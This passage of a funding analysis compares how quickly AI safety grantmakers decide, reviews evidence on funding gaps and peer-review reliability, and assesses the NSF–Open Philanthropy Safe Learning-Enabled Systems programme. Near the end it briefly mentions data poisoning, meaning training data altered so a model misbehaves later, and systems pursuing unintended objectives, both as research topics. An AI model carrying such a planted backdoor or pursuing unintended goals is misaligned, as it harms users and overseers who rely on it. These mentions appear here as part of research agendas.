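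The number of applications is part of the problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and one of the Recommenders, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the latest round had more than 200 applications even after the Speculators had filtered them. The fund expects a Recommender to spend about 30 hours on the round, which is less than nine minutes per application if divided equally. Mowshowitz consistently spent longer than that, sometimes several times as long, and still felt short of time. Better software and AI tools helped, but he thought the process was clearly breaking down. Another Recommender, in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), called the process slow and bad for both applicants and Recommenders.

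Thirty hours is less than one working week, so no single Recommender spends most of the five months reading. Most of that time probably goes on waiting for people to fit the reading and meetings around their other work, much as the Long-Term Future Fund had to do.

A lab that misses the deadline can now wait much longer than it would have a few years ago. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists two rounds a year from 2020 to 2023 but only one main round a year in 2024 and 2025. If the 2027 round follows the same calendar as 2026, a lab that applied on 23 April 2026 will hear in September 2027, 17 months later. A Speculation Grant is therefore especially useful just after a deadline.

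Some university labs win these grants. The database Longterm Wiki lists a 2025 grant of $170,000 to Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University, and grants of between $50,000 and $300,000 to other organisations.

### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who helped design Speculation Grants and worked on the Long-Term Future Fund, launched Lightcone Commons in the summer of 2026 to try to run something like the S-Process every three months. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected several funders to give a total of $15 million to $25 million in the first round. They included Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving. Educational institutions can apply.

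The first deadline was 22 August 2026, with recommendations due by about 22 October and money within another month. Habryka aimed to answer later applicants by about 22 January 2027. If the platform keeps to this schedule, a lab that applies at the deadline waits two months for an answer, while one that applies the day after waits five. A lab that applies at a random time would wait about three and a half months on average, plus up to another month for the money.

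Several changes should make this pace possible. Evaluators don't have to review every application and can stick to subjects they know. They also keep their rankings from one round to the next, so Habryka expects them to spend 20 to 30 hours on updates each quarter, after a larger effort at the start. A lab no longer needs a Speculation Grant for the evaluators to consider it on equal terms.

Some steps could still cause delays. All the funders have to approve the final allocation, and if one of them changes it, the others get a chance to respond. They then promise to send the money within two months, which is longer than the one month applicants should expect. Until the platform has completed a few rounds, a lab should probably plan for two months.

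The platform also has its own version of Speculation Grants. A funder can give someone a budget to make grants immediately, and the next round repays that budget if the project wins money. Habryka said these direct grants would be limited in the first round. In later rounds, he wants most successful applicants to receive at least part of their funding within one or two weeks of applying.

Habryka made similar promises for an earlier project, Lightspeed Grants. His *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (2023) offered an answer within 14 days to applicants who opted for quick grants and within 30 to 60 days to everyone else. Lightspeed Grants later organised $9.62 million in grants, nearly twice its original budget of $5 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This shows that the team can distribute a lot of money, but doesn't show whether it met its deadlines.

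### Coefficient Giving and other larger funders

Coefficient Giving can make much bigger grants than a small fund, but there is less evidence about how quickly it answers applicants. The woman who chaired the Long-Term Future Fund until 2023 also worked at Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. She said her experience at the fund led her to push her Open Philanthropy team to move faster and simplify its grantmaking. This suggests there was room for improvement, but it doesn't show how long applicants waited.

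When people criticised the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, the head of EA Funds replied that Open Philanthropy was not clearly faster, and that he had heard similar complaints about it and about the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He was defending his own organisation, so this is not neutral evidence. Still, the Transformative AI Fund's announcement also says that large funders work at a scale where it is rarely practical to answer within weeks. A lab would be wise to ask Coefficient Giving for its current response time before planning a hire around a grant decision.

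Large grants can also be decided quickly. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered grants of mostly $100,000 to $2 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. After a first application that should take under an hour, the foundation expected to reply within four weeks and make a final decision within eight, about a third of NSF's six months. It also assessed applications as they arrived instead of waiting for the 23 October deadline. These times were again only expectations, and the call covered one fairly narrow subject, but it would suit some AI policy labs.

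### Promised and measured times

The measured times in the table are all decision times.

| Funder | Promised or expected time | Measured time | Usual grant size | Can a university lab apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Eight weeks, typically four | Median 29 days (2022–23); mean 54 days (all years to 2023) | About $40,000 on average | No, closed in August 2026 |
| Transformative AI Fund | No figure at launch | First report due by the end of 2026 | Below $150,000 | Yes, existing organisations can propose new projects |
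| Survival and Flourishing Fund, Speculation Grant | From one week, with no fixed limit; money usually within a month of approval | No figure | Limited by a Speculator's budget, typically $400,000 | Yes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, S-Process | About four to five months to a decision in 2026; six to eight months for the whole round | About five months for one applicant | Examples from $50,000 to $300,000 | Yes, and several labs at one university can apply |
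| Lightcone Commons | Two months; money within another month | No figure | Varies by funder | Yes |

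## What does a slow decision cost a lab, and what does it buy?

A slow decision harms a lab most when someone's job or a PhD place depends on it. In medical research, gaps of one to three months between grants made people noticeably more likely to stop working in the US. A long review usually brings more expert opinions, written comments and a larger award. The opinions help weed out weak proposals but are much worse at showing which strong ones will succeed.

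### The academic calendar

US universities mostly admit PhD students in computing once a year. Applications usually close in December, departments make offers in February and March, and students generally have until 15 April to choose. They start in August or September.

A delayed decision can push a student's start back a year or not affect it at all. If NSF approves a project in January instead of the previous August, the PI can still offer a place for the same autumn. But when approval slips from March to late April, the PI has probably missed the admissions round, and the student starts a year later. The 2025 shutdown alone could have delayed a decision by as long as that slip from March to late April.

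Even an on-time decision can come at a bad time for recruiting students. If a lab submits a proposal for the February target date, NSF would decide in August, when that year's students are about to arrive, so the lab could wait another 13 months for a new student. For the September date, NSF would decide in March, which is just early enough to recruit a student for that fall if nothing goes wrong.

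At worst, a lab loses a full year. Some departments admit students before a grant is certain and pay them to teach if it isn't awarded. A PI may also find a student already in the department. Postdocs can start at any time of year, but a good candidate may have other offers. EA Funds warns that applicants who can't get money in time may settle for something safer, such as a secure job where they would do less good.

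### Proposals that go out of date

An AI proposal can also become outdated during review. SWE-bench, a test of whether AI systems can fix real software problems, came out in October 2023, when the best model solved about 2 per cent of them. By April 2024, some of the same researchers had released a system that solved about 12 per cent. A lab that had applied to NSF in October to study why models failed the test would have had to rethink its plan before NSF made a decision, even if that decision came on time.

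A slow decision matters more for some proposals than for others. A plan to measure one model's weaknesses may be useless a year later. The question of how people can check work they could not do themselves should stay relevant much longer, and the lab can use newer models when the money comes. Slow funding may therefore push labs towards general questions and away from urgent tests of current systems, although it is hard to say how often.

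### When the money stops

The best evidence on staff comes from *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024), which studied labs with an R01, the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). An R01 usually lasts four or five years, after which the PI can apply to renew it. The study covered only grants that NIH renewed between 2005 and 2018. For about a fifth of these, the new money started more than 30 days after the old grant ended. The median gap in these cases was 88 days.

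The researchers used university records to identify whom each lab paid and tax records to see where those people worked afterwards. They compared people in labs that had a funding gap with people in labs whose grants also ended that year but whose funding continued without a gap. They looked at how each group's employment changed over time, so a steady difference that already existed between the groups would not distort the result.

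They also separated labs with a single R01 (about 4,200 people) from labs with several (about 13,500). The table shows how much a gap changed the chance of having no job in the US over the following five years.

| People | Change in percentage points | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in labs with one R01 | +3.0 | Yes |
| PhD students and postdocs in those labs | +6.1 | Yes |
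| Professors in those labs | +0.3 | No |
| Other staff in those labs | +2.6 | Only weakly |
| Everyone in labs with several R01s | −0.9 | No |

Among people in labs with a single R01 and no funding gap, the share without a US job rose from 4.2 per cent just before the grant ended to 12.3 per cent five years after. A gap made that increase more than a third larger. About half of the additional people without US jobs had left the country, and most of them also published less. People from labs with a gap who kept working in the US earned about 20 per cent less than those whose labs had none.

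Short funding gaps did at least as much harm as long ones. Gaps of 30 to 90 days raised the chance of having no US job by 4.5 percentage points, while the effect of longer gaps was too small to distinguish from zero. This may be because nobody knows at the start how long a gap will last. One PI told the researchers that a technician had already taken another job by the time the money came. Another PI worked under a union contract that required six months' warning to staff if funding was not yet secure. A prompt decision could therefore help a lab keep people even if the money arrived later.

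Funding gaps did not occur at random. NIH may have dealt with the best renewals first, in which case weaker labs would have had more gaps and might have lost more people anyway. But the labs with gaps had, if anything, published slightly more than the others, and the result barely changed when the researchers accounted for how many times each PI had resubmitted. Labs with several R01s also showed no effect, although a hidden difference in quality should have appeared there too.

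Tham (2023), in *Science, interrupted*, used similar data to study lab spending. From three months before the grant ended until a year after, labs with a single R01 and a funding gap spent about half as much as comparable labs without a gap. In the worst month they spent 96 per cent less. Most of the drop was in pay, and spending took about nine months after the grant ended to catch up. Labs with several R01s kept their spending fairly steady by moving people between grants. The data were too noisy to show whether the gaps led to fewer publications.

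An AI safety lab with only one large grant is much like a single-R01 lab. But these studies measure gaps between grants, which are not quite the same as slow decisions. If a lab has other money and is waiting to start an additional project, a slow decision delays the work but may not put anyone out of a job. AI researchers may also find well-paid work in industry more easily than medical researchers do, so a gap could harm the person who leaves less while hurting the lab just as much.

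### Fast Grants

The economist Tyler Cowen, the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu launched Fast Grants in April 2020 to fund COVID-19 research without most of the usual wait. In an essay for the online magazine Future, they say the application form took less than half an hour and the first decisions came within 48 hours. Later rounds took up to two weeks. They raised over $50 million in 2020 and made more than 260 grants.

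The founders later surveyed the people they had funded, and 80 took part, according to *Nature*'s *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021). About two thirds said the work would not have happened without the grant, and about a third said the grant had sped it up by a few months.

These answers are weak evidence because the grantees were judging their own grants, had reason to be grateful, and may have hoped for more money. The survey also left out rejected applicants, some of whom may have done the same kind of work with money from elsewhere. The founders admit that most grantees might eventually have found another funder. Their best guess is that some important work happened about six months earlier than it would have otherwise.

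Like the studies of funding gaps, this evidence comes from biomedical research, and from an emergency in which a few months could affect many lives. Other funders were also having more trouble than usual. Shahar Avin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, told *Nature* that it was not yet clear whether the projects would produce results as good as those from slower funding, and the survey could not measure this.

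### What the extra months pay for

An NSF proposal that goes to outside experts typically gets about four written reviews, and the lab can read them even if NSF rejects the proposal. This feedback is useful because most proposals fail, and a PI who learns that reviewers doubted one experiment can redesign it before applying again. NSF also has to exclude reviewers with conflicts of interest, which is harder in a small field such as AI safety.

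Donna Ginther, an economist at the University of Kansas, told *Nature* that public funders tolerate failure much less than private ones because taxpayers are paying, so they review more rigorously and conservatively. A foundation answers mainly to its donors and can accept a few embarrassing grants if the others do well.

NSF's awards are also larger and longer than most fast grants. It makes sense to check a larger award more carefully, because a mistake wastes more money and shuts out more applicants.

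Several experts can read an application in much less than six months, and much of a slower funder's extra time goes on organising the reviews. At least three people read every application that Fast Grants funded, even in the first 48 hours. Its 20 reviewers spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours each on more than 6,000 applications, or roughly four to eight minutes per application. Fast Grants saved time by using a very short form, not requiring reviewers to agree, and considering only PIs who were already working on COVID-19.

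### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers often disagree about the same proposal. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The stable habits of particular reviewers explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. Much more was due to the application or remained unexplained. Experts chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members. A funder therefore can't fix the problem just by replacing a few erratic reviewers or finding more specialised ones.

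The reliability of review scores is the share of their variation that comes from differences between the proposals. The rest comes from the reviewers and from chance. An early study of NSF reviews, which Hesselberg and colleagues cite, put the reliability of a single reviewer at 0.17 to 0.37.

Averaging several reviews reduces the effect of chance. If one reviewer has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviewers has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The table applies this formula to the lowest and highest NSF figures.

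| Number of reviewers | If one reviewer's reliability is 0.17 | If one reviewer's reliability is 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Researchers commonly call a reliability of 0.75 good, and reaching it would take between 6 and 15 reviewers. Four reviewers are clearly better than one, but each extra reviewer adds less than the one before. NSF's recent move from three required reviews to two noticeably reduces reliability. So does letting one person approve a Speculation Grant, if that person is about as reliable as a typical NSF reviewer.

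It is less clear what the panel meeting adds. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes a study in which two panels scored the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' scores before it. In another study, discussion moved about one application in ten across the likely funding line. A meeting can change which proposals win without making the choice more reliable. It may still help in ways these figures don't measure, for example if one reviewer spots an error the others overlooked.

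### How well reviewers predict success

Even reviewers who agree may be wrong about which projects will succeed. The largest studies of how well reviewers predict success also use NIH grants, and they measure success by publications and citations.

The economists Li and Agha examined more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. The blog Nintil quotes their finding that grants with review scores about ten points worse produced 16 per cent fewer papers in the most-cited 5 per cent, and 22 per cent fewer in the most-cited 0.1 per cent. On average, then, reviewers recognised better projects.

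Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best fifth, because NIH now rarely funds anything below that. Among these grants, scores explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in productivity. In a random pair with one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better score about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

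Reviewers can therefore separate strong proposals from weak ones, but they struggle to rank the strong ones. NSF recently funded about one proposal in five, so many of its hardest decisions are probably between proposals that reviewers can barely tell apart. An Australian study that Wang cites found that 59 per cent of the winning grants would sometimes have lost with different reviewers, and that only 9 per cent of all applications would have won every time.

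Most such studies can't show what rejected projects would have achieved. Wang got around this by studying the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference that publishes the scores of rejected papers. Wang followed 10,625 rejected papers from 2017 to 2024 and asked which ones the conference should have accepted if it had had room for 10 per cent more.

The rejected papers with the best average scores later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations, on average, than papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. The latter did about as well as papers drawn at random.

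This is awkward for fast funders, because speed often depends on letting one enthusiast decide. Fast Grants looked for projects that at least one or two reviewers strongly supported, and a single Speculator can approve a Speculation Grant. But Wang's reviewers were scoring finished papers and had no money at stake. A Speculator with a limited budget, whose next budget depends on choosing well, has more reason to be careful. Citations are also only a rough measure of the value of AI safety research, since a method that prevents a serious accident may attract fewer of them than a popular benchmark.

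There is some evidence that NSF can choose well with little review. The Good Science Project describes a study of the agency's earlier scheme for small, fast, exploratory grants. The study found that about one in ten led to transformative results. Without the same figure for ordinary NSF awards, we can't tell whether quick decisions were better or worse than slow ones.

### What speed costs

Quick decisions usually come with little written feedback because funders have little time to write it. A lab rejected within a week can apply elsewhere sooner, but it may not know whether the idea was weak, the budget was too high or the fund had run out of money.

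Reviewers with only a few minutes per application also have to rely more on what they already know about the applicant, which can favour well-connected labs. One former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund did not return after a break, partly because they had become sceptical of giving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. Fast Grants did not formally consider a university's reputation, yet a large share of its grants went to people at the top 20 institutions. Their applications may have been better, or reviewers from leading universities may have favoured them. The founders say they cared more about finding promising work quickly than about perfect fairness.

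Well-known professors may also impress NSF reviewers, so NSF review does not remove their advantage. But its conflict-of-interest rules and written reviews make favouritism somewhat harder to hide.

A fast grant is also often too small for a university lab's main costs. Spread over the five years or so of a PhD, a $150,000 grant, near the top of the Transformative AI Fund's usual range, comes to $30,000 a year. That would have to cover the student's stipend, tuition and computing as well as indirect costs. The same grant could pay for a postdoc for about a year, or for an experiment that persuades a larger funder. The small size is partly the funder's choice, since a foundation can decide quickly on a large grant if it accepts more risk.

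### Decision speed and grant length

How quickly a funder decides is separate from how long the grant lasts, though people often complain about slow funders and short grants together. A funder can take a week to decide on a six-month grant, or a year to decide on a five-year grant.

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, studied only grant length and size. They asked professors across the main US research universities how they would respond to a hypothetical grant of random size and length. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not those without tenure, who may need results soon to keep their jobs. With longer grants, both groups also said they would put less emphasis on working fast. But changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15 to 30 per cent shifted the professors' choices by only one or two percentage points.

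The professors also cared much more about money than time. Myers and Tham estimated that a grant's value to them was roughly proportional to *A*^0.8 × *D*^0.2, where *A* is the amount and *D* is the number of years, so making a grant 1 per cent larger adds about four times as much value as making it 1 per cent longer. The median grant at these universities was $300,000 over three years. A professor with that grant would give up only about $21,000 for a fourth year to spend the rest.

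This suggests that researchers who ask for longer grants mostly want more money in total, not the same amount spread over more years. In practice, longer grants do tend to be larger, by about $500,000 on average for each extra year. This makes some well-known comparisons hard to interpret. Scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, produced more papers that were highly cited, and more that were rarely cited, than similar NIH grantees. But the institute's grants were longer, larger and less restrictive, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

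In the Fast Grants survey, 57 per cent of respondents spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications. Faster decisions alone would not shorten those applications, but longer grants would let labs apply less often, and simpler forms would also help. In the same survey, 78 per cent said they would change their research a lot if they could spend their existing money freely, which is a complaint about restrictions rather than speed.

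The table sorts the common complaints.

| Complaint | What it mainly concerns | Would a faster decision help? |
|---|---|---|
| The lab missed PhD admissions while it waited | Decision speed | Yes, if the answer came before offers went out |
| The proposal was out of date when the money came | Decision speed | Yes |
| A postdoc left before the next grant started | Both | Yes, but a longer grant would also make such gaps rarer |
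| The PI spends too much time applying | Grant length and the application form | Not by itself |
| The lab avoids projects that may take years to work | Grant length and job security | No |
| The grant can't support a student for a whole PhD | Grant length and size | No |

Fast but short grants can leave a lab's staff less secure than one slow, long award. Suppose a lab pays a postdoc from one-year grants, and each new grant has an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time. To keep the postdoc for four years without a gap, the lab needs three grants after the first, and the chance that all three arrive on time is about 51 per cent. A single four-year award avoids that risk, even if the lab has to wait seven months for it.

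## What happened when Open Philanthropy put money through NSF?

In 2023 and 2024, Open Philanthropy helped pay for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), an NSF programme on AI safety. The partnership gave researchers at many US universities several years of funding for safety work. Although the first round went quickly by NSF's standards, with projects starting four to six months after the deadline, there is no sign that the partnership made NSF faster. NSF chose the projects, and most of those in the first round dealt with robots, vehicles and other physical systems.

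### What NSF offered

NSF posted the SLES call on 27 February 2023, reportedly after about a year of negotiation. It planned to spend $10 million in each of fiscal 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would pass the money on to research projects. Its partner foundation, Good Ventures, also publicly supported the programme. The other $15 million presumably had to come from NSF's own budget.

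Labs could apply for one of two kinds of project under NSF's 2023 call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, with deadlines of 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024.

| | Foundation project | Synergy project |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | Up to $800,000 | $800,001 to $1.5 million |
| Length | Up to three years | Up to four years |
| Awards planned at each deadline | Up to 5 | Up to 4 |
| Tests on an actual system | Optional | Required |

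If NSF had made every planned award at the maximum size, each round would have cost exactly $10 million.

A learning-enabled system is one with a machine-learning component, such as a self-driving car or a program that helps doctors diagnose patients. Applicants had to define safety precisely for the whole system, then explain how they would show, mathematically or experimentally, that the system met that definition. They could study how a system performs in rare events or unfamiliar conditions, or look inside a trained model for problems that ordinary testing would miss. NSF's examples of bad behaviour included a system that competently pursues an objective nobody intended, which is close to what AI safety researchers mean by misalignment.

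NSF excluded projects that would improve safety only as a by-product of better performance. For example, a team couldn't justify a project to raise a driving system's accuracy on standard tests by arguing that more accurate cars crash less.

It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so a lab could not apply to study how people trick a language model into ignoring its safeguards. NSF may have wanted to avoid overlap with its other work. Michael Littman, who then directed its AI division, told Federal News Network that NSF had separate programmes for particular problems in AI and computer security.

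### Who chose the projects

NSF managed the review and made the awards. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe, read the proposals, and see panel summaries and reviews without the reviewers' names, but they had no vote. Their employees could not take part in a proposal, even by writing a letter of support. Once the projects began, NSF shared the annual and final reports with both organizations.

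Open Philanthropy therefore had most of its influence before the call opened, while the partners were agreeing on the programme's aims. If it disliked NSF's choices, its main remedy was to refuse to fund another round. Keeping Open Philanthropy out of the selection probably protected NSF as well. Open Philanthropy already funded much of the AI safety field, so other applicants might have suspected favouritism if it had helped pick the winners.

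### How long the awards took

NSF held a webinar for applicants on 5 April 2023 and closed the first round seven weeks later. NSF (2023) announced the winners on 31 October. Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* has a start date of 1 October, before the announcement. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* started on 1 December.

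The announcement covered only the first round, so the best evidence on the second comes from individual awards. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*, a project of almost $1.5 million, began on 30 August 2024. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study computer-controlled physical systems, lists two more projects, led by researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech, that began on 1 October.

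| Event | Date | Days after that round's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| First deadline | 26 May 2023 | 0 |
| Arizona State's project starts | 1 October 2023 | 128 |
| NSF announces all the first-round projects | 31 October 2023 | 158 |
| Six-month target ends | 26 November 2023 | 184 |
| Augusta's project starts | 1 December 2023 | 189 |
| Second deadline | 16 January 2024 | 0 |
| Six-month target ends | 16 July 2024 | 182 |
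| New Hampshire's project starts | 30 August 2024 | 227 |
| Purdue and Georgia Tech projects start | 1 October 2024 | 259 |

NSF met its target for the first-round winners, since it had announced all of them by day 158. It may also have met the target in the second round, but the known start dates don't prove it because a project can start well after NSF approves it. If NSF approved the projects on 16 July, the last day of the target, and its grants office then took the full 30 days, the awards would have gone out on 15 August, before any of those start dates.

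The gap between deadline and start date was roughly two to three months longer for the known second-round projects than for those in the first round. The federal budget year may explain much of the difference. NSF had set aside $10 million for each fiscal year, so it had about four months after the May deadline to commit the first year's money, but more than eight months after the January deadline to commit the second year's. Three of the five known start dates fall on 1 October, the first day of a new fiscal year.

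An October start also falls just after that year's PhD students arrive, so some PIs may have had to wait until the following August to take on a new student.

The long gap between deadlines was a bigger problem for labs that were not ready in May 2023. A lab that missed the first deadline by a day had to wait almost eight months for the second. If it then won an award and started at the same time as the known second-round projects, it waited 15 to 16 months in total.

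The review followed NSF's normal procedure, and the philanthropic partners don't seem to have sped it up or slowed it down.

### What the projects studied

In the first round, NSF made 11 awards totaling $10.9 million to teams at 15 universities. It had planned nine awards totaling $10 million. NSF's summaries show that about eight of the 11 projects concerned robots, vehicles, power systems or the learning methods used to control them. Two were mainly about generative AI. The last, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was on how a model can detect data unlike anything in its training.

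One of the projects on physical systems shows how this work can be relevant to AI more generally. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes a plan by Nikolai Matni and George Pappas at the University of Pennsylvania to train a system in varied and deliberately difficult conditions. After deployment, the system would try to detect when it had encountered something new, and balance staying safe against learning more. Its developers would then use what it had learned to improve the next version.

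Matni gave the example of a four-legged robot, which may learn far more about safety from one slip on a patch of oil than from hours of walking on flat ground. He and Pappas wanted a theory for predicting which data would be most useful for safety. They planned to test their methods on a robot in a search-and-rescue scenario, but hoped the methods would work for many other systems.

One of the two generative AI projects, at Harvard, sought mathematical assurance that systems like ChatGPT would behave as intended. The other, at UCLA and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, aimed to check whether AI programs obey safety constraints and to align the programs with human values.

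The second round also included some work on language models. Adams (2024) reports in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* that Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at Illinois were awarded $800,000. Researchers often measure a model's safety by asking people to label its answers, which is slow and depends on who does the labelling. Zhao and Zhang wanted to calculate safety measures directly from the model's output. These would test whether the model handles unfamiliar questions sensibly, answers similar questions consistently, and does what its users want without misleading them.

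The other known second-round projects were closer to robotics. The Purdue team planned to find and repair faults in self-driving software when cars nearly collide, and the New Hampshire team wanted robots to learn from people how to help older adults live safely at home. The Georgia Tech project, CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, uses control theory and related methods to keep systems safe in extreme events.

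Critics of government funding for AI safety had worried that NSF would mostly support established academics who relabelled their existing research as safety. The awards partly support that concern, because many winners worked on problems that control engineers had studied for decades. But those engineers were already trying to guarantee that machines behave safely, which is what NSF had asked for. It is hard to tell from a project summary whether a researcher has changed direction or only retitled a proposal.

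### The meeting of February 2025

NSF required the winners to budget for annual meetings. On 26 February 2025, about 80 people attended one that the computer scientist Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most SLES investigators had a background in control theory, cyber-physical systems (computer-controlled machines) or formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification. So the organisers also invited specialists in machine-learning theory and language models.

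The participants did not settle on one definition of safety. Some meant that a system stays out of dangerous states, others that it withstands attacks, and others that people can understand what it will do and why. They agreed that safety depends on context; for example, a robot that spills water in a laboratory causes less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs care.

They also found serious gaps in all the main ways of checking that a system is safe:

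| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and simulation | Widely used | No formal guarantee |
| Formal verification | Strong guarantees, even in the worst case | Hard to apply to large models |
| Statistical methods | More practical for complex systems | May miss rare failures |
| Monitoring during use | Observes the system's real behaviour | Often has no correct answer to compare it with |

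The participants mainly recommended that developers make safety a design goal from the start, along with accuracy. They thought this would require a research programme combining formal methods, machine-learning theory, foundation models and the study of how people use AI. They also argued that such research particularly suits government-funded academics, since companies find it hard to make money from safety. The argument is reasonable, though many of the people making it depended on government grants.

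One of the four working groups discussed attacks on AI systems, the subject NSF had excluded from the call. In one such attack, data poisoning, an attacker alters a model's training data to make it misbehave later. The group considered data poisoning underexplored for robots and for AI agents that use other software, so these researchers, at least, had come to consider the excluded subject important.

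The participants also discussed results from their projects, but the report is mostly an agenda for future research and gives little idea of what the awards had achieved. It was early to judge anyway, since the second-round projects had been running for less than six months.

### Why there was no third round

NSF has not renewed SLES. Its archived web page for the programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, lists no later call and gives no reason. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have explained the decision either.

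The programme may simply have ended as planned. NSF had budgeted only for fiscal 2023 and 2024, and *NSF Pursuing AI-Based Safe Learning-Enabled Systems Research*, an article from the trade group Potomac Officers Club, described the January 2024 deadline as the final one. But some researchers seem to have hoped for more funding. The report on the 2025 meeting calls the two rounds the "first two iterations", and Zhao and Zhang told Adams they planned to ask NSF for further support when their award ended.

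A renewal in 2025 would have been difficult anyway. In February, Littman told Baek (2025), in *Man + Machine*, that the new administration had largely ended AI policy work that had taken about two years. He no longer knew which of his NSF priorities were still valid, and the agency could not replace him when he left that summer because of a hiring freeze. He was not talking specifically about SLES, so this is only a possible explanation.

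### What the partnership added

If NSF kept to its plan, it added three dollars to every dollar from Open Philanthropy. It is less clear how much of NSF's money was new to AI safety, because NSF might have funded some of the same researchers through its ordinary programmes. Still, a call devoted to safety made it much easier for safety proposals to win funding, since they no longer had to compete with every other kind of AI research.

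SLES also reached people whom a philanthropic funder might never have met, because any accredited US university or college could apply. FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, has considered only researchers nominated by experts with a strong record when distributing a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy. It had little capacity to evaluate applications, according to its *Grantmaking* page. A control theorist unknown to those experts could still have won an SLES award.

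NSF already had program officers and reviewers who knew fields such as control theory, while Open Philanthropy would have had to find its own. An NSF award may also help a researcher's standing within a university. Naira Hovakimyan, who led a first-round project at Illinois on how autonomous systems can adapt safely to unexpected changes, told Tucker that the award was very prestigious.

The NSF awards also lasted longer than some direct grants. In January 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $1 million over two years for a Harvard group led by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas to study what language models represent internally about their users and themselves, according to Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research*. That was $500,000 a year, compared with an average of $375,000 a year for the largest Synergy award, but the Synergy award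 could last twice as long.

Augusta University's award was $270,913 over three years, or about $90,000 a year. After indirect costs, that might support little more than one PhD student.

### What Open Philanthropy gave up

The clearest drawback was that Open Philanthropy gave up control over which projects to fund. It could help write a call for proposals that welcomed research on misaligned AI, but it could not make NSF choose more of that research. It also seems to have played little part in the programme afterwards. The list of participants at the 2025 meeting includes six NSF staff and nobody from Open Philanthropy.

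Working through NSF also caused delay, which began long before the deadline. If the negotiations took a year, about 19 months passed between the first talks and the first known project. Some of that work would not have been needed for a second programme, but none followed.

Other partnerships between governments and private funders may not be much quicker. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with backing from companies and philanthropic organisations. It took about seven months to announce its first grants, compared with eight months from the call to the announcement of winners for SLES.

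Sending money through NSF also exposes projects to changes in federal policy. In May 2025, NSF began requiring grantees to certify that they do not run programmes promoting diversity, equity and inclusion in violation of federal law, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations*. In April 2026, NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley. Grant Witness (2026) warns that such suspensions do not appear in public grant records, even if they have no end date. Berkeley took part in two first-round SLES projects, but it is not known whether the grant for either was among the 18.

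Going through NSF also left less of Open Philanthropy's money for research, because NSF set no special limit on indirect costs for SLES and a university could charge its full negotiated rate. At a rate of 60 per cent on all direct costs, $5 million pays for about $3.1 million of research. Under the 10 per cent limit that Coefficient Giving now applies to universities, it would pay for at least $4.5 million.

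Whether the partnership was still a good deal depends mainly on how much NSF would have spent on similar research anyway, and how useful the projects it funded were compared with those Open Philanthropy could have funded directly. The table assumes that NSF spent the full $20 million at a 60 per cent indirect cost rate. The last column shows how much of the additional research had to be as useful as a direct grant for the partnership to break even, if the rest was worth nothing.

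| NSF's spending on similar research without the partnership | Additional research, excluding indirect costs | Share that had to be as useful as a direct grant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $12.5 million | 36% |
| $5 million | $9.4 million | 48% |
| $10 million | $6.3 million | 73% |

Two of the 11 first-round projects were mainly about generative AI. A donor who cared only about generative AI would probably have done better with direct grants, even on the assumption most favourable to NSF. The partnership could have been a reasonable choice for a donor who thought that work on safe robots and vehicles would also help with more advanced AI, if NSF would not have funded most of that work anyway.

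## Can NSF fund AI safety research faster?

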